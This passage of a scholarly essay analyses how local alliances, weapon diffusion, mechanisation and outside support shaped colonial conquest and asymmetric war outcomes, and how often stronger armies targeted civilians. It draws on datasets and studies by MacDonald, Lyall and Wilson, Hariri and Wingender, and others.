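In his view, the relationships have to exist beforehand. An invader who arrives as a stranger can pay people to collaborate, but he cannot tell the reliable ones from the opportunists, and he has no track record to make his promises believable.

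MacDonald's three British cases are India from 1798 to 1805, South Africa from 1842 to 1854 and Nigeria from 1884 to 1897. In India the East India Company had traded, lent troops and made treaties for decades. When the ruler of Awadh, a northern state, died in 1797, members of the royal family competed for British support. The gap in weapons was small. At Assaye in 1803 Maratha artillery and infantry killed or wounded more than a third of the troops that Arthur Wellesley engaged, but he still won, with an army made up mostly of Indians. In South Africa Britain had weaker local ties and did worse. It fought two expensive wars with the Xhosa, and in 1854 it gave up the land it had annexed north of the Orange River. He notes that new British agents on that frontier often could not win the trust that chiefs had given their predecessors.

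*Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 6* (McAllister, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015) contains three reviews of MacDonald's book and MacDonald's reply. Peter Liberman observes that the British had few earlier ties in the Niger Delta but subdued it because its communities were so divided. Division among the defenders therefore seems to matter more than friendship with the invader. Adria Lawrence, who studies the French Empire, doubts that ties must exist before a conquest, since in both African cases the British made allies during it. She adds that invaders can cause the division they benefit from. In 1904 a Moroccan bandit kidnapped several Europeans, and France made the sultan meet the bandit's demands, which strengthened the sultan's rivals. France later argued that Morocco had become ungovernable and needed a protector. MacDonald accepts that this happened but replies that most collaborators had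 known the conquerors long before anyone planned a conquest.

Liberman's other objection is harder to answer. By a count in MacDonald's own book, nearly half of all conquests outside the core of the state system since 1815 took place in the 1880s and 1890s. Modern rifles, which were slow to spread, had just given Western armies a lead, and settlers and their descendants were extending their hold on the interiors of the United States, Argentina and Chile in the same years. Liberman cannot imagine a change in social ties that would have affected so many places at once, and MacDonald's reply does not address the point. But quinine, steamers and rivalry among European governments had reached the same places by then, so the timing is better evidence for the role of industrial power in general than for that of rifles in particular.

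The historian Michael Neiberg points to the Opium Wars, which Britain won with few local allies. MacDonald answers that rebellions, especially the Taiping Rebellion, had weakened the Qing, and that Chinese officials with an interest in foreign trade pressed the court to compromise. But the Taiping Rebellion began in 1850, eight years after the *Nemesis* and the rest of the British fleet had won the first war.

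Industrial technology better explains when the great wave of conquest came, while local politics better explains which places were easily conquered. In practice the two were hard to separate. In 1897 the Royal Niger Company defeated the far larger army of Nupe, in what is now Nigeria, with about 30 European officers, 500 African soldiers and several Maxim guns. The company could not have won without the guns, and it could not have found 500 more Europeans to replace the African soldiers.

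### How often the stronger side won

Two datasets cover two centuries of wars. The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft, in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005), counts 200 "asymmetric" wars since 1800. He multiplies each side's population by the size of its armed forces, without accounting for weapons, and includes a war if the stronger side's product is at least ten times the weaker side's. A state therefore qualifies as the stronger side if both its population and its armed forces are only a little more than three times as large as its opponent's.

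| Period | Wars | Won by the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% |

The stronger side won 92 of 112 wars (82 percent) in the nineteenth century and 49 of 86 (57 percent) in the twentieth. This difference of 25 percentage points has a standard error of about 6, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for a drop within the twentieth century is weaker, because that drop amounts to seven wars out of 43.

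Arreguín-Toft's overall figure, that the stronger side won 71.5 percent of 200 wars, works out at 143 victories, two more than in the four periods combined. The 200 wars include two that the periods leave out, Afghanistan in 2002 and Iraq in 2003, so the total must count both as wins for the stronger side. But the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021, and a win rate depends heavily on when the researcher decides who won.

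Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, study 286 guerrilla wars between 1800 and 2005, in which the rebels mostly avoided open battle. Each war caused at least 1,000 battle deaths, with at least 100 on each side. They count a war as a government win if the government destroyed the rebel organisation or the war ended without political concessions, a draw if it granted some demands, and a loss if it granted nearly all of them. Great powers won 81 percent of these wars before the First World War and 40 percent afterwards. Other states' win rate fell from 80 percent to 33 percent. The nineteenth-century list is surely incomplete, as Lyall and Wilson say, especially for wars in which a government wiped out the rebels and their society. Those missing cases were government victories, so the true fall was probably larger.

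The sample includes governments that fought their own citizens, so it does not isolate colonial wars. But the fall was nearly identical for great powers and everyone else, so any explanation must apply to more than empires.

### Why governments began to lose

One theory is that the weaker side learned to fight differently. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft 2001) distinguishes direct strategies from indirect ones. Strong attackers can attack the enemy's army directly or use "barbarism", which includes attacks on civilians, while weak defenders can defend directly or wage guerrilla war. If a strong army seeks battle and the defenders give battle, its strength quickly decides the war. If they refuse, the war drags on until the public or rival politicians in the strong state lose patience. Arreguín-Toft found that the strong side won 76 percent of wars in which both sides fought directly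 or both fought indirectly (barbarism against guerrilla war), and lost 63 percent of those in which the approaches differed.

This fits Omdurman and Kabul well. Lyall and Wilson object that a changing war is hard to reduce to one strategy, and that his first test doesn't account for terrain, type of government or the exact balance of power. A bigger problem is that all 286 wars in their own data were guerrilla wars, yet the governments' success rate still halved, so the spread of guerrilla methods can't explain that fall.

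Lyall and Wilson argue that armies became worse at defeating rebellions because they mechanised. Until the First World War, soldiers took or bought most of their food from local people. They were often brutal, but this contact taught them the language, the feuds and who could be bribed. A mechanised army brings its fuel and spare parts from home, lives on large bases and needs many of its soldiers to run and repair vehicles. Its soldiers meet fewer local people, so they are worse at telling rebels from bystanders. The army then punishes bystanders by mistake and drives them to join the rebellion.

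They test this by counting soldiers per armoured vehicle and sorting armies into four groups, from more than 834 soldiers per vehicle to fewer than 109. After 1917, moving from the least to the most mechanised group cuts a government's expected chance of winning by 50 percent, with a margin of error from 7 to 89 percent. The effect remains when armies are compared within the same decade, so it is less likely to be a side effect of some other modern trend. Governments that used more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, compared with 41 of 103 for the rest. This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because governments send many helicopters to wars that are already going badly.

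Even railways may have hurt governments' chances of winning. They appear in 22 of the 119 wars of the earlier era, and governments did somewhat worse in those, averaging 1.41 against 1.68 on a scale where 2 is a win. But all 22 date from after 1870, so other changes late in the century could explain the difference.

Lyall and Wilson illustrate the mechanism by comparing two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003–04. The 101st Air Assault Division had about 68 soldiers per vehicle and sent out 200 to 250 patrols a day, mostly on foot. The 4th Infantry Division had ten soldiers per vehicle. Its task force was 75 percent larger than the 101st but ran only 169 patrols a day, and most of those soldiers stayed in their vehicles. The 101st gathered more information and did better. However, the 4th held Saddam Hussein's home region, where hostility was likely however many vehicles the Americans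 used. After the 101st left Mosul in early 2004, a smaller force replaced it, and by November insurgents had overrun much of the city. Foot patrols seem to have provided information as long as there were enough soldiers to carry them out.

Nationalism is the most familiar explanation and the hardest to measure. Lyall and Wilson use foreign occupation as a proxy for it. They find that after 1917 an occupier was 59 percent less likely to win than a home government in similar circumstances, though they find no such disadvantage before then. They read this as a sign that mass nationalism is a twentieth-century phenomenon. However, the earlier estimate is so imprecise (coefficient 0.04, standard error 0.76) that it is compatible with an equally large disadvantage. Nationalism probably made foreign rule harder to impose, but these regressions can't show when it began to do so. Nationalism also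 does little to explain why home governments lost more often too.

Outside help has the most consistent effect. Rebels with both foreign aid and a refuge across a border reduced a government's chance of victory by 87 percent after 1917, and the effect was at least as strong in the nineteenth century. Such help can therefore explain the fall only if it became more common. It probably did, because the Cold War gave rebels two rich patrons and decolonisation surrounded the remaining colonies with friendly new states. Tunisia and Morocco, for example, sheltered Algerian fighters after France left both countries in 1956.

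The remaining explanation is that great powers lose political support for the war at home. The political scientist Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that a great power has little at stake in a small war, while its opponent fights for survival, so the great power gives up first. Arreguín-Toft replies that strong states often convince themselves that everything is at stake. Britain fought two small Boer republics from 1899 because it believed that the sea route to India, and with it the empire, depended on the Cape. Arreguín-Toft adds that the gap in power was just as wide in 1850 as in 1950, so Mack's theory cannot explain why strong states have lost more often over time. Democracies are not the only governments that tire of war. Lyall and Wilson find that stable democracies did no worse than other governments after 1945, and Portugal, a dictatorship, fought in Africa for 13 years until its own officers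 overthrew it in 1974.

The fall had several causes. The statistical evidence is strongest for mechanisation and outside support. A growing refusal to accept foreign rule also contributed, but nobody has measured it well.

### Battles, wars and territory

Armies with industrial weapons won most battles against opponents who lacked them and fought in the open, but they won wars less reliably. In the nineteenth century, governments with more material power, as measured by the Correlates of War index, were more likely to defeat guerrillas. Lyall and Wilson find no reliable link between material power and victory after 1917.

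Holding territory was harder still, and after 1945 military success was no longer enough to do it. By 1960 France had more than 400,000 troops in Algeria, had fenced off the Tunisian border and had broken up most of the large rebel units, but it conceded independence in 1962. Britain had beaten the Mau Mau rebels in Kenya by 1956 but left in 1963. It gave up most of its other African colonies without fighting a war in them, so defeat by guerrillas cannot be the main reason its empire ended.

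Erik Gartzke and Dominic Rohner, in *The Political Economy of Imperialism, Decolonization and Development* (2011), offer an explanation that covers these cases. New technology makes expansion cheap for a while, then weapons spread and soldiers' wages rise. Economic growth also makes land and minerals less valuable to a rich country than trade and skilled labour. Suppose a colony yields 100 a year and its garrison costs 50. If rising wages double that cost and the yield falls to 80, the colony loses 20 a year, even though the garrison can still win every battle.

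The theory explains the British withdrawals better than the French and Portuguese wars. France fought for nearly eight years to keep Algeria, where about a million settlers lived and prospectors had recently found oil. The theory also fits poorly with the 1930s, when Germany, Italy and Japan, all industrial countries, attempted conquest. But it does help explain why a government with the strongest army in a territory may still decide to leave, which win rates do not show. Most nineteenth-century colonies had paid for their own garrisons and supplied most of the soldiers. When local people would no longer do either, the colonial power had to use its own conscripts and taxes, and its superior weapons did not reduce that burden.

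## How long a lead in weapons lasted

To explain the end of empire, Gartzke and Rohner assume that new weapons favour their first owners only until others get them. The length of this lead limits what a conqueror can do. If subduing a neighbour takes three years, a five-year lead leaves time for one such war and a fifty-year lead leaves time for sixteen.

A state can also stay ahead for longer than it has exclusive use of any one weapon. Suppose one state adopts a new weapon every five years and another copies each one twenty years later. The second state eventually gets every weapon but stays about four behind. The late nineteenth century was like this for slow adopters, because ten of the 29 weapon types in Hariri and Wingender's list first appeared between 1848 and 1898, an average of one every five years.

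### How quickly states copied one another

New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve. A few users adopt the technology early, most follow quickly once it has proved effective, and a few adopt it late. In *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression*, Hariri and Wingender (2025) find this pattern for breech-loading rifles, artillery with a recoil mechanism, early tanks, the first jet fighters and armed drones.

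The curve for the breech-loading rifle is the steepest. Prussia issued the rifle in 1848, but at first only a few of its allies copied it. Then Prussia defeated Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866, and by 1870 only a few states were still without breech-loaders. Prussia's lead lasted about two decades counting from 1848, but only about four years from its victory over Austria. It kept the lead while other governments doubted the rifle, and its victories removed that doubt. In 1866 France adopted a breech-loader with about twice the range, so Prussia had the worse rifle when the two countries fought in 1870. Prussia still won, largely because it had better artillery and mobilised faster.

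Artillery, tanks and jets spread more slowly and had not reached every state after fifty years. Hariri and Wingender think this is probably because they cost far more than rifles and because small states could rely on allies or remoteness instead.

States can be compared by their adoption lag, the number of years between a weapon's first adoption anywhere and its adoption by a given state. France adopted artillery with a recoil mechanism in 1898 and Germany in 1904, so Germany's lag was six years. The leading group of western Europe, Russia and the United States had average lags of five to ten years. Even these states were usually some years behind, because none of them led throughout. Prussia and then Germany led for much of the nineteenth century, and the United States for most of the twentieth.

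Hariri and Wingender then tested what made adoption faster, using 1,064 pairs of a state and a weapon. Their equation is

L(i,j) = aᵢ + aⱼ − Σₖ bₖxₖ(i,j) + u

where L is the lag of state *i* for weapon *j*, aᵢ and aⱼ are constants for the state and the weapon, the x's are five yes-or-no conditions, and u is an error term. Each b is the number of years by which a condition shortens the lag.

| Condition | Tested alone | All five together | All five, with state constants |
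|---|---|---|---|
| At war within ten years of the weapon's invention | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| A neighbour adopted it within ten years | 7.0 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Above-median material resources | 7.3 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Above-median income per person | 6.3 | 4.5 | −0.3 |
| Democracy | 4.5 | 1.3 | −0.2 |

In the first two columns of results, which compare different states, rich and powerful states adopt weapons sooner. The last column compares how quickly the same state adopted different weapons, and only war and neighbours remain statistically significant there. Wealth and resources may still matter, but a state's rank in them changes so slowly that the state constants absorb most of their effect.

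Threatened states seem to adopt new weapons faster. But some of the wars came after the adoption, and a government that has just bought better guns may be more willing to fight. Neighbours also react to each other and often buy from the same suppliers, so the regression can't show who prompted whom. It also leaves out states that never adopted a weapon, which makes weapons seem to have spread faster than they did.

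The largest omission is the peoples Europeans colonised, such as the Zulu, the Asante and the Māori. For them, historians have to rely on trade records and histories of particular wars.

### Guns outside the state system

Zanzibar was the main port of entry for guns into East Africa. In *Firearms in the East African Hinterland*, Pawełczak (2025) uses British consular reports to estimate that Zanzibar imported about 23,000 guns in 1859–60 and 133,000 in 1878–79. The later figure is rough because he derived it from the value of the shipments, assuming a price of two silver thalers per gun. He also cites the historian John Iliffe's estimate that about half the communities in what is now Tanzania used firearms by 1890.

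Breech-loaders became common in Europe in the mid-1860s, and discarded ones reached East Africa from the 1870s. This delay of roughly a decade was not much longer than the average lag among the leading states. But most guns on the market there were still muzzle-loaders, and some reportedly fell apart after the fourth or fifth shot. Damp also ruined the powder. In 1870 the explorer Richard Burton advised travellers to the tropics to take flintlocks, which needed no percussion caps. Where supplies were unreliable, the older weapon could be the better one. An index that ranks weapons by sophistication would not reflect this.

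Those who did get modern rifles often faced an enemy who had already adopted newer weapons. Bwana Heri, a leader of the 1888–90 rising against the Germans, had a small cannon, men armed mostly with breech-loaders, and a palisade four metres high backed with packed earth. The German-led force still took his fort, killing about 106 defenders and losing nine men. At Kibosho, on Kilimanjaro, defenders with Martini-Henry rifles held a stone fort against artillery and a Maxim gun for little more than a day.

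The Māori of New Zealand closed the gap more fully. Northern tribes began buying muskets from traders in the early nineteenth century, paying with flax and food. For some years this gave them a great advantage over tribes without muskets, with terrible results, but by the mid-1830s most tribes had them. The Māori also added trenches and underground shelters to their fortified villages. At Ōhaeawai in 1845, the defenders sheltered from a bombardment and then shot about a hundred of the British troops who charged them. Britain eventually won much of the North Island by sending more than 10,000 soldiers, who could fight all year while Māori fighters had to go home to plant and harvest.

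Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia, the victor of Adwa, got guns from several countries that distrusted one another. According to Forgotten Weapons' *The Gras in Ethiopia*, Russia sent rifles to help a fellow Orthodox country, and France sent them to block Italian expansion. Italy also sold him guns until relations broke down. The military-history site Weapons and Warfare gives an estimate of up to 100,000 breech-loaders in his army by 1896, which is best treated as an upper limit. Jonathan Grant, in *Rulers, guns, and money*, argues that arms firms pursued their own profits, often against the diplomatic interests of their governments. Competition, which Hoffman credits with Europe's lead in weapons, therefore also helped spread those weapons to Europe's opponents.

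### Attempts to stop the spread

The Sultanate of Zanzibar depended on the caravan trade and did not want people along the routes to have usable muskets, so it restricted or banned gunpowder sales to non-Muslims. Pawełczak finds that this worked to some extent near the coast, where the sultan had customs posts and garrisons. Powder was very scarce there, and most of the Mijikenda peoples near Mombasa still fought only with bows at the end of the pre-colonial period.

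Farther inland the sultan had little control, and selling guns was very profitable. In the 1880s Arab traders sold the ruler Mirambo two Winchester rifles, worth a total of ten thalers on the coast, for ivory worth at least 400. The sultan's own governors also broke the rules by arming non-Muslims whenever they needed help against rebels.

European governments attempted something similar on a much larger scale with the Brussels Act of 1890, which 17 governments signed. The act, officially the *General Act for the repression of the African slave trade*, lists restrictions on firearms, "at least of those of modern pattern", among the means of ending that trade. According to the text in The Gazette, the restricted zone ran from 20 degrees north to 22 degrees south and from the Atlantic to the Indian Ocean. Importers had to leave their guns in an officially supervised warehouse. A copy in the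 Qatar Digital Library's *File 5/6 I Brussels Conference and general rules and procedure* specifies that, with some exceptions, officials could not release rifles, magazine guns or breech-loaders. Traders could still sell smoothbore flintlocks and ordinary gunpowder.

The humanitarian purpose suited governments that were conquering the continent. *Banning the sale of modern firearms in Africa* (Brahm 2021) shows that the German government drafted the scheme after a naval blockade of the East African coast in 1888–89, and that the ban served the joint interests of the imperial powers. *Zoning Control* (2022) argues that the Act's zones gave Europeans a legal basis for colonial rule.

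Enforcement was patchy. When a member of parliament asked in 1894 how Britain would apply the Act in parts of East Africa outside its protectorates, the government replied, according to Hansard, that signatories could stop the traffic where they were able to exercise authority. They could not yet do so in much of the interior. A British report of about 1901, in the Qatar Digital Library's *File 869/1904 Pt 1 'Arms Traffic'*, describes a trading house in French-ruled Djibouti selling 100 to 200 rifles to a few men from Jeddah. Arab dhows also carried guns from Djibouti to the Yemeni coast and passed them to Somali boats. In 1908 six governments signed a further protocol, now in the Federal Archives' *Einführung von Feuerwaffen und Munition in Afrika*, that prohibited arms imports into part of the Congo region, which strongly suggests that the first agreement had not worked well there.

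No one knows how many modern rifles Africans would have had without the Act. It took effect in 1892, when the region already had very large numbers of guns and much of the conquest was under way, so it can explain little of the gap in the 1880s. It probably had more effect on the supply of cartridges, which armies used up and few African smiths could make. It probably also mattered more in places where colonial governments already held the ports. Ethiopia lay inside the zone it covered but still armed itself, because its suppliers had different aims.

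### Owning, making and organising

Buying guns closed only part of a gap in weapons, because armies also needed ammunition and training. African Arguments' *The Untold Story of the Battle of Adowa* contrasts Menelik's army with those of the Asante, in what is now Ghana, and Dahomey, in what is now Benin. The Asante often ran out of bullets and fired iron slugs from flintlocks. Dahomey bought Krupp cannon but did not properly train men to use them, and the French defeated it quickly. Samori Ture's subjects in West Africa copied advanced European guns, according to Pawełczak, and Samori held out against France for nearly two decades.

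The political scientist Michael Horowitz turned this distinction into a general theory, which he calls adoption-capacity theory. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argues that whether a state can adopt a new way of fighting depends on whether it can pay for it and whether it can change its recruitment, training and operations to suit. States that cannot do both can look for a countermeasure, find an ally or move towards neutrality.

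Aircraft carriers require so much money and reorganisation that very few navies use them well. According to a review of Horowitz's book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, most countries chose submarines and anti-ship missiles instead. Suicide bombing is cheap but hard for an established organisation to absorb, which Horowitz uses to explain why al-Qaeda adopted it and the older Provisional IRA did not. Critics in an H-Diplo/ISSF exchange object that he measures a group's flexibility by its age, and think size would be a better guide. This objection weakens his test on terrorist groups more than his account of navies. The theory's general weakness is that organisational capacity is hard to observe before an army succeeds or fails.

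Indian rulers tried to acquire European military organisation as well as guns. In 1784 the Maratha ruler Mahadji Sindhia hired Benoît de Boigne, an officer from Savoy, who built him brigades of drilled infantry with good artillery. When war with the East India Company began in 1803, the successors of these brigades inflicted the heavy British losses at Assaye. But the Company offered generous terms to officers who left Maratha service. Many accepted, and Pierre Perron, the French commander of Sindhia's army, surrendered within weeks of the war's start. The army had adopted European methods but had no reliable supply of officers who could command with them.

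In 1853 four American warships, two of them steamers, entered Edo Bay, and the following year Japan signed a treaty opening two ports. After a civil war in 1868, the new government sent students abroad and hired foreign experts, and it later replaced its foreign instructors with Japanese ones. It introduced conscription in 1873, and by 1876 it had used warships to force a treaty on Korea similar to the one Japan had signed with the Americans. In 1880 it adopted a breech-loading rifle of Japanese design. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, although it still relied on British yards for its battleships in the second war.

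Such reforms need a government that can tax and command, and the arms trade sometimes made such a government harder to build. Pawełczak argues that in East Africa even occasional caravan trading brought small communities enough guns to resist absorption by larger states. But only the larger states could train specialised units and mobilise labour for forts, so the spread of guns partly undermined the organisation needed to use them against a European army.

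Ethiopia had that organisation in 1896 but did not then develop a large arms industry. In October 1935, as Italy invaded again, the Otago Daily Times' *Ancient Arms of Abyssinian Forces* showed piles of old-fashioned rifles and reported that thousands of modern weapons were arriving after the end of an embargo. Ethiopia had closed the gap in rifles, but over those forty years Italy had gained a new lead with aircraft, tanks and poison gas. Italy took Addis Ababa in May 1936.

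### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. For those four years, only the United States had a weapon that could destroy a city, and it did not use that weapon to conquer anyone.

One explanation is that the lead was smaller than it looked. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946, thirteen in mid-1947 and about fifty in mid-1948. It stored them in pieces, and a team of 39 needed two days to assemble one. Only about thirty bombers could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities might kill 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The committee did not expect this to force a surrender or to keep the Soviet army out of western Europe. The United States had also sent most of its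 soldiers home, so it lacked the troops to occupy the Soviet Union.

Others stress moral restraint. President Truman told officials in 1948 that the bomb was not an ordinary military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that such feelings gradually grew into a "nuclear taboo". If so, the taboo was probably weak during the monopoly. A third view is that American leaders wanted allies, bases and open markets more than territory. American leaders still tried to benefit politically from the bomb. During the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948, Truman sent bombers to Britain of the same type that had attacked Hiroshima, although these particular aircraft could not carry atomic weapons.

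The shortage of bombs is the best-documented reason the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before 1949, but the shortage was partly a choice. A government set on conquest would have built bombs faster and kept a larger army. American leaders also expected their lead to last longer than it did. In 1948 the CIA thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, so they felt less pressure to act than if they had known the Soviets would test one in 1949. The case shows that a state can hold a very large lead and decline to use it for conquest, but we can't tell from a single case which motive was decisive.

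The Soviet Union caught up in four years because it spent heavily and had spies inside the American project. Few other countries followed, though Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Horowitz attributes the slow spread to the cost and to the fact that many capable states preferred American protection to building their own bombs. The gap between nuclear powers and most other countries has lasted eighty years.

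## Whether stronger armies killed more civilians

In August 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which had none, and killed more than 100,000 people, most of them civilians. It used no others in war while it was the only country that had them. A large lead in weapons makes mass killing possible but not certain, and scholars disagree about how much it adds to the risk.

One view is that soldiers commit more atrocities when they cannot lose and their enemies cannot retaliate, because they risk little by burning a village or shooting prisoners. The opposing view is that weapons only provide the means to commit atrocities, and that an army's conduct depends on what its government wants from the war, what its soldiers believe about the enemy and how firmly its officers control them. A much stronger army might even kill fewer civilians, since it can win by fighting enemy soldiers.

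### Wars between states

The closest thing to a direct test is Morrow (2009), *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, which covers the interstate wars of the twentieth century. It scores how well each side kept to the laws of war on matters such as prisoners, bombing and the treatment of civilians, on four levels from full compliance to frequent major violations. Compliance was lowest on the treatment of civilians. Stronger states broke the rules slightly more often than weaker ones, but only where the two sides had not both ratified the relevant treaty. The enemy's conduct mattered far more. When both states had ratified, a state's compliance was about one level lower if its enemy broke the rules freely than if its enemy kept them.

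Morrow's exceptions support the impunity view better than his averages do. In many of the cases where one side behaved well and the other committed frequent major violations, the well-behaved side had little ability to retaliate. North Korea, for example, had no real way to retaliate for the UN bombing of its cities. Morrow's earlier article, *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), attributes restraint to agreements that both sides have publicly accepted and can enforce on each other. European governments did not recognise most of the peoples they colonised as parties to such treaties, and those peoples could not bomb or blockade Europe. The small effect of power in Morrow's data may therefore understate its effect in colonial wars.

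Downes (2006), in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, explains civilian victimisation in interstate wars by two other conditions. The first is desperation in a long war of attrition, when a government attacks civilians to save its own soldiers and make the enemy give up, as Britain did when it tried to starve Germany by blockade in the First World War. The second is a plan to annex land, which gives the attacker a reason to remove people who might later rebel. Desperation should be most common between near-equals, because a very unequal war seldom becomes a long stalemate. Downes makes the same point in *Targeting Civilians in War* about the American-led wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003, where quick victories over a much weaker army let democracies win without targeting civilians. However, the 2003 invasion was followed by years of guerrilla war.

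### Civilian victimisation in colonial wars

MacDonald used his list of 193 colonial war cases from 1816 to 2003 to test whether these findings hold outside the state system. He drew on about 600 sources in six languages, including soldiers' letters and diaries and, where he could find them, accounts by the colonised. He recorded what commanders allowed their troops to do, regardless of what ministers at home had declared.

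The Zulu rebellion of 1906 shows how the coding works. Chiefdoms in Natal refused to pay a new poll tax, and colonial militias burned their villages and crops. The militias' commander wrote that he could not starve the rebels out by sitting on the hills and had to destroy their food. In one district his men burned more than 7,000 huts. They took few prisoners and used expanding bullets. About 3,000 to 4,000 Africans died, against 24 whites. MacDonald codes the war as a case of civilian victimisation and gives it the worst possible score for treatment of civilians, treatment of prisoners and use of inhumane weapons. The deaths were too few to count as mass killing.

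| | Colonial wars | Interstate wars |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian victimisation, whole period | 76% | 31% |
| – nineteenth century | 69% | 6% |
| – twentieth century | 87% | 38% |
| Mass killing, whole period | 12.4% | 5.7% |
| – nineteenth century | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| – twentieth century | 20.6% | 6.9% |

Downes had earlier found that colonial powers targeted civilians in only 29 percent of cases. MacDonald gives two reasons for the difference. Downes used 84 cases from an older list, and historians have since uncovered abuses in wars that were once considered models of restraint, such as Britain's suppression of the Arab revolt of 1936.

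A third reason is that MacDonald's coding rules, set out in his appendix, *Identifying Cases of Colonial Wars*, are broader than Downes's. Downes counted massacre, starvation, indiscriminate bombardment and forced relocation. MacDonald added village burning and collective punishments such as fines, embargoes and curfews. Village burning occurred in 72 percent of his cases, so the wider definition could account for much of the increase. The colonial rate of 76 percent and the interstate rate of 31 percent, which comes from Downes, therefore do not measure quite the same thing. But colonial armies destroyed food supplies in 45 percent of MacDonald's cases, and if that counts as starvation, the colonial rate would still exceed the interstate rate under Downes's narrower rules.

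The figures for mass killing have the opposite fault, because their threshold of 50,000 deaths excludes the destruction of any people that numbered fewer than 50,000 to begin with. Such peoples often faced the widest gaps in weapons. The 24 cases that meet the threshold include several against well-armed opponents, such as the Vietnamese nationalists who defeated France in 1954.

MacDonald cites the historian Bouda Etemad's estimate that wars of colonial expansion killed 25 to 30 million people, 95 percent of them civilians. Colonial armies were too small to have shot that many people, so the estimate only makes sense if it includes deaths from hunger and disease after armies burned crops and forced people to flee. In most of these places, nobody kept records of those deaths.

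### What made colonial armies target civilians

MacDonald then compares colonial wars with one another. His regressions control for the colonial power's war aims, type of government, military capability, treaty commitments and military professionalism, and for the length of the war. The table below lists the four conditions that stand out. Its last column shows how many times each one multiplies the odds of civilian victimisation, based on his coefficients.

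| Condition | Chance without it | Chance with it | Difference in percentage points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy uses guerrilla tactics | 79% | 97% | 18 | 8 |
| Enemy perceived as racially different | 33% | 79% | 46 | 7 |
| Settler colony, compared with direct rule | 19% | 81% | 61 | 19 |
| Indirect rule, compared with direct rule | 19% | 53% | 34 | 5 |

Racial difference and guerrilla tactics matter about equally when measured in odds. Racial difference seems to matter far more in percentage points because the starting points differ, and a chance that is already 79 percent cannot rise by 46 points.

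Settlers wanted land, cattle and labour, and had more to gain from destroying a neighbouring society than officials who expected to go home. Governments also needed settler militias and were reluctant to restrain them. At Guelma in Algeria in 1945, settler vigilantes executed over a quarter of the town's adult males. Under indirect rule, local allies used colonial wars to take revenge on their own enemies. In 1906 British officials in northern Nigeria stood by while African levies massacred the people of Satiru, a town that had rebelled. Where a colonial state had its own police and courts, it relied less on settler militias and local allies and could control them better.

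The result for race is the least secure. Only about 21 of the 193 cases involved an enemy whom the colonial power regarded as racially similar, and the effect is not statistically significant without the control variables. Most of those enemies, such as the Boers and Spanish American rebels, also had European weapons. Armies that spared them may have done so because of their race, their weapons or both, and the regressions cannot separate the two because they do not include a measure of the enemy's weapons.

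They do include a measure of the colonial power's strength, which has a negative coefficient of −3.55, with a standard error of 1.99. At face value, an empire whose share of the world's military capabilities was ten percentage points higher had about 30 percent lower odds of targeting civilians. But the measure is the Correlates of War index of national capabilities, which gives an empire one score a year whomever it was fighting, so the result is weaker evidence against the impunity view than it looks. Britain had the same score in 1846 for its wars with the Sikhs, who had drilled infantry and good artillery, and the Xhosa in southern Africa, who had neither. MacDonald records civilian victimisation in the Xhosa war and none in the Sikh one.

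The negative coefficient seems mostly to reflect Britain, which had the highest scores for much of the period. In MacDonald's case list, Britain targeted civilians in about three-fifths of its wars and the other powers in about 85 percent of theirs. When he compares each empire only with itself, the coefficient shrinks to −0.43 with a standard error of 5.6, which is compatible with almost any effect, positive or negative. A proper test would need data on both sides' weapons in every colonial war, and no such dataset exists.

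### From open battle to burned villages

A gap in weapons can also endanger civilians indirectly, by changing how the weaker side fights. Fighters who expect to lose in the open withdraw to forests and mountains and rely on ambushes. They get food, shelter and information from villages. The stronger army may then attack the villages, which are easier to find than the fighters.

*Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay, 2004) studied 147 wars between 1945 and 2000 and found that mass killing was often a deliberate strategy against strong guerrilla movements. The title comes from Mao Zedong's comparison of guerrillas to fish and the people to the sea. Valentino describes the civilians who support guerrillas as "virtually defenseless and impossible to conceal" (quoted in Political Violence at Glance, *Political Violence Thought of the Week*, 2012).

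Colonial officers had reached the same conclusion long before. *Savage War as People's War* (2022) describes the doctrine that the German officer Hermann von Wissmann drew from his African campaigns. It held that the enemy attacks by surprise and disappears among the population, that no battle is decisive, and that the whole country and its people become the battlefield. British officials in Malaya applied a less lethal version from the early 1950s. They moved villagers into guarded settlements and rationed their food, in what World Peace Foundation's *From the Colonial War Handbooks* calls "Operation Starvation".

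MacDonald compares two of the East India Company's wars. In 1845–46 the Sikhs fought the Company in set-piece battles. British officers praised their courage, and the two sides exchanged prisoners. In 1855 the Santals, a people of Bengal, fought a guerrilla campaign, burning rival villages and attacking railway works. The Company's governor-general decided that they had "ceased to deserve mercy", and troops systematically destroyed their villages. The better-armed enemy received better treatment from the same government. But tactics were not the only difference, since the Sikhs had a state that could negotiate, while the Company regarded the Santals as rebellious subjects.

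The weaker side's use of guerrilla tactics probably explains only part of the violence. Suppose a wide gap raises the share of peoples who fight as guerrillas from 40 to 70 percent, and guerrilla tactics raise the chance of civilian victimisation by MacDonald's 18 percentage points. The gap would then raise that chance by 0.3 × 18, or about 5 points. The 40 and 70 percent figures are invented, because nobody has measured how often poor weapons led peoples to use guerrilla tactics. Some fought that way because they knew the ground or had always fought in small bands.

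### Muskets in New Zealand and the Chatham Islands

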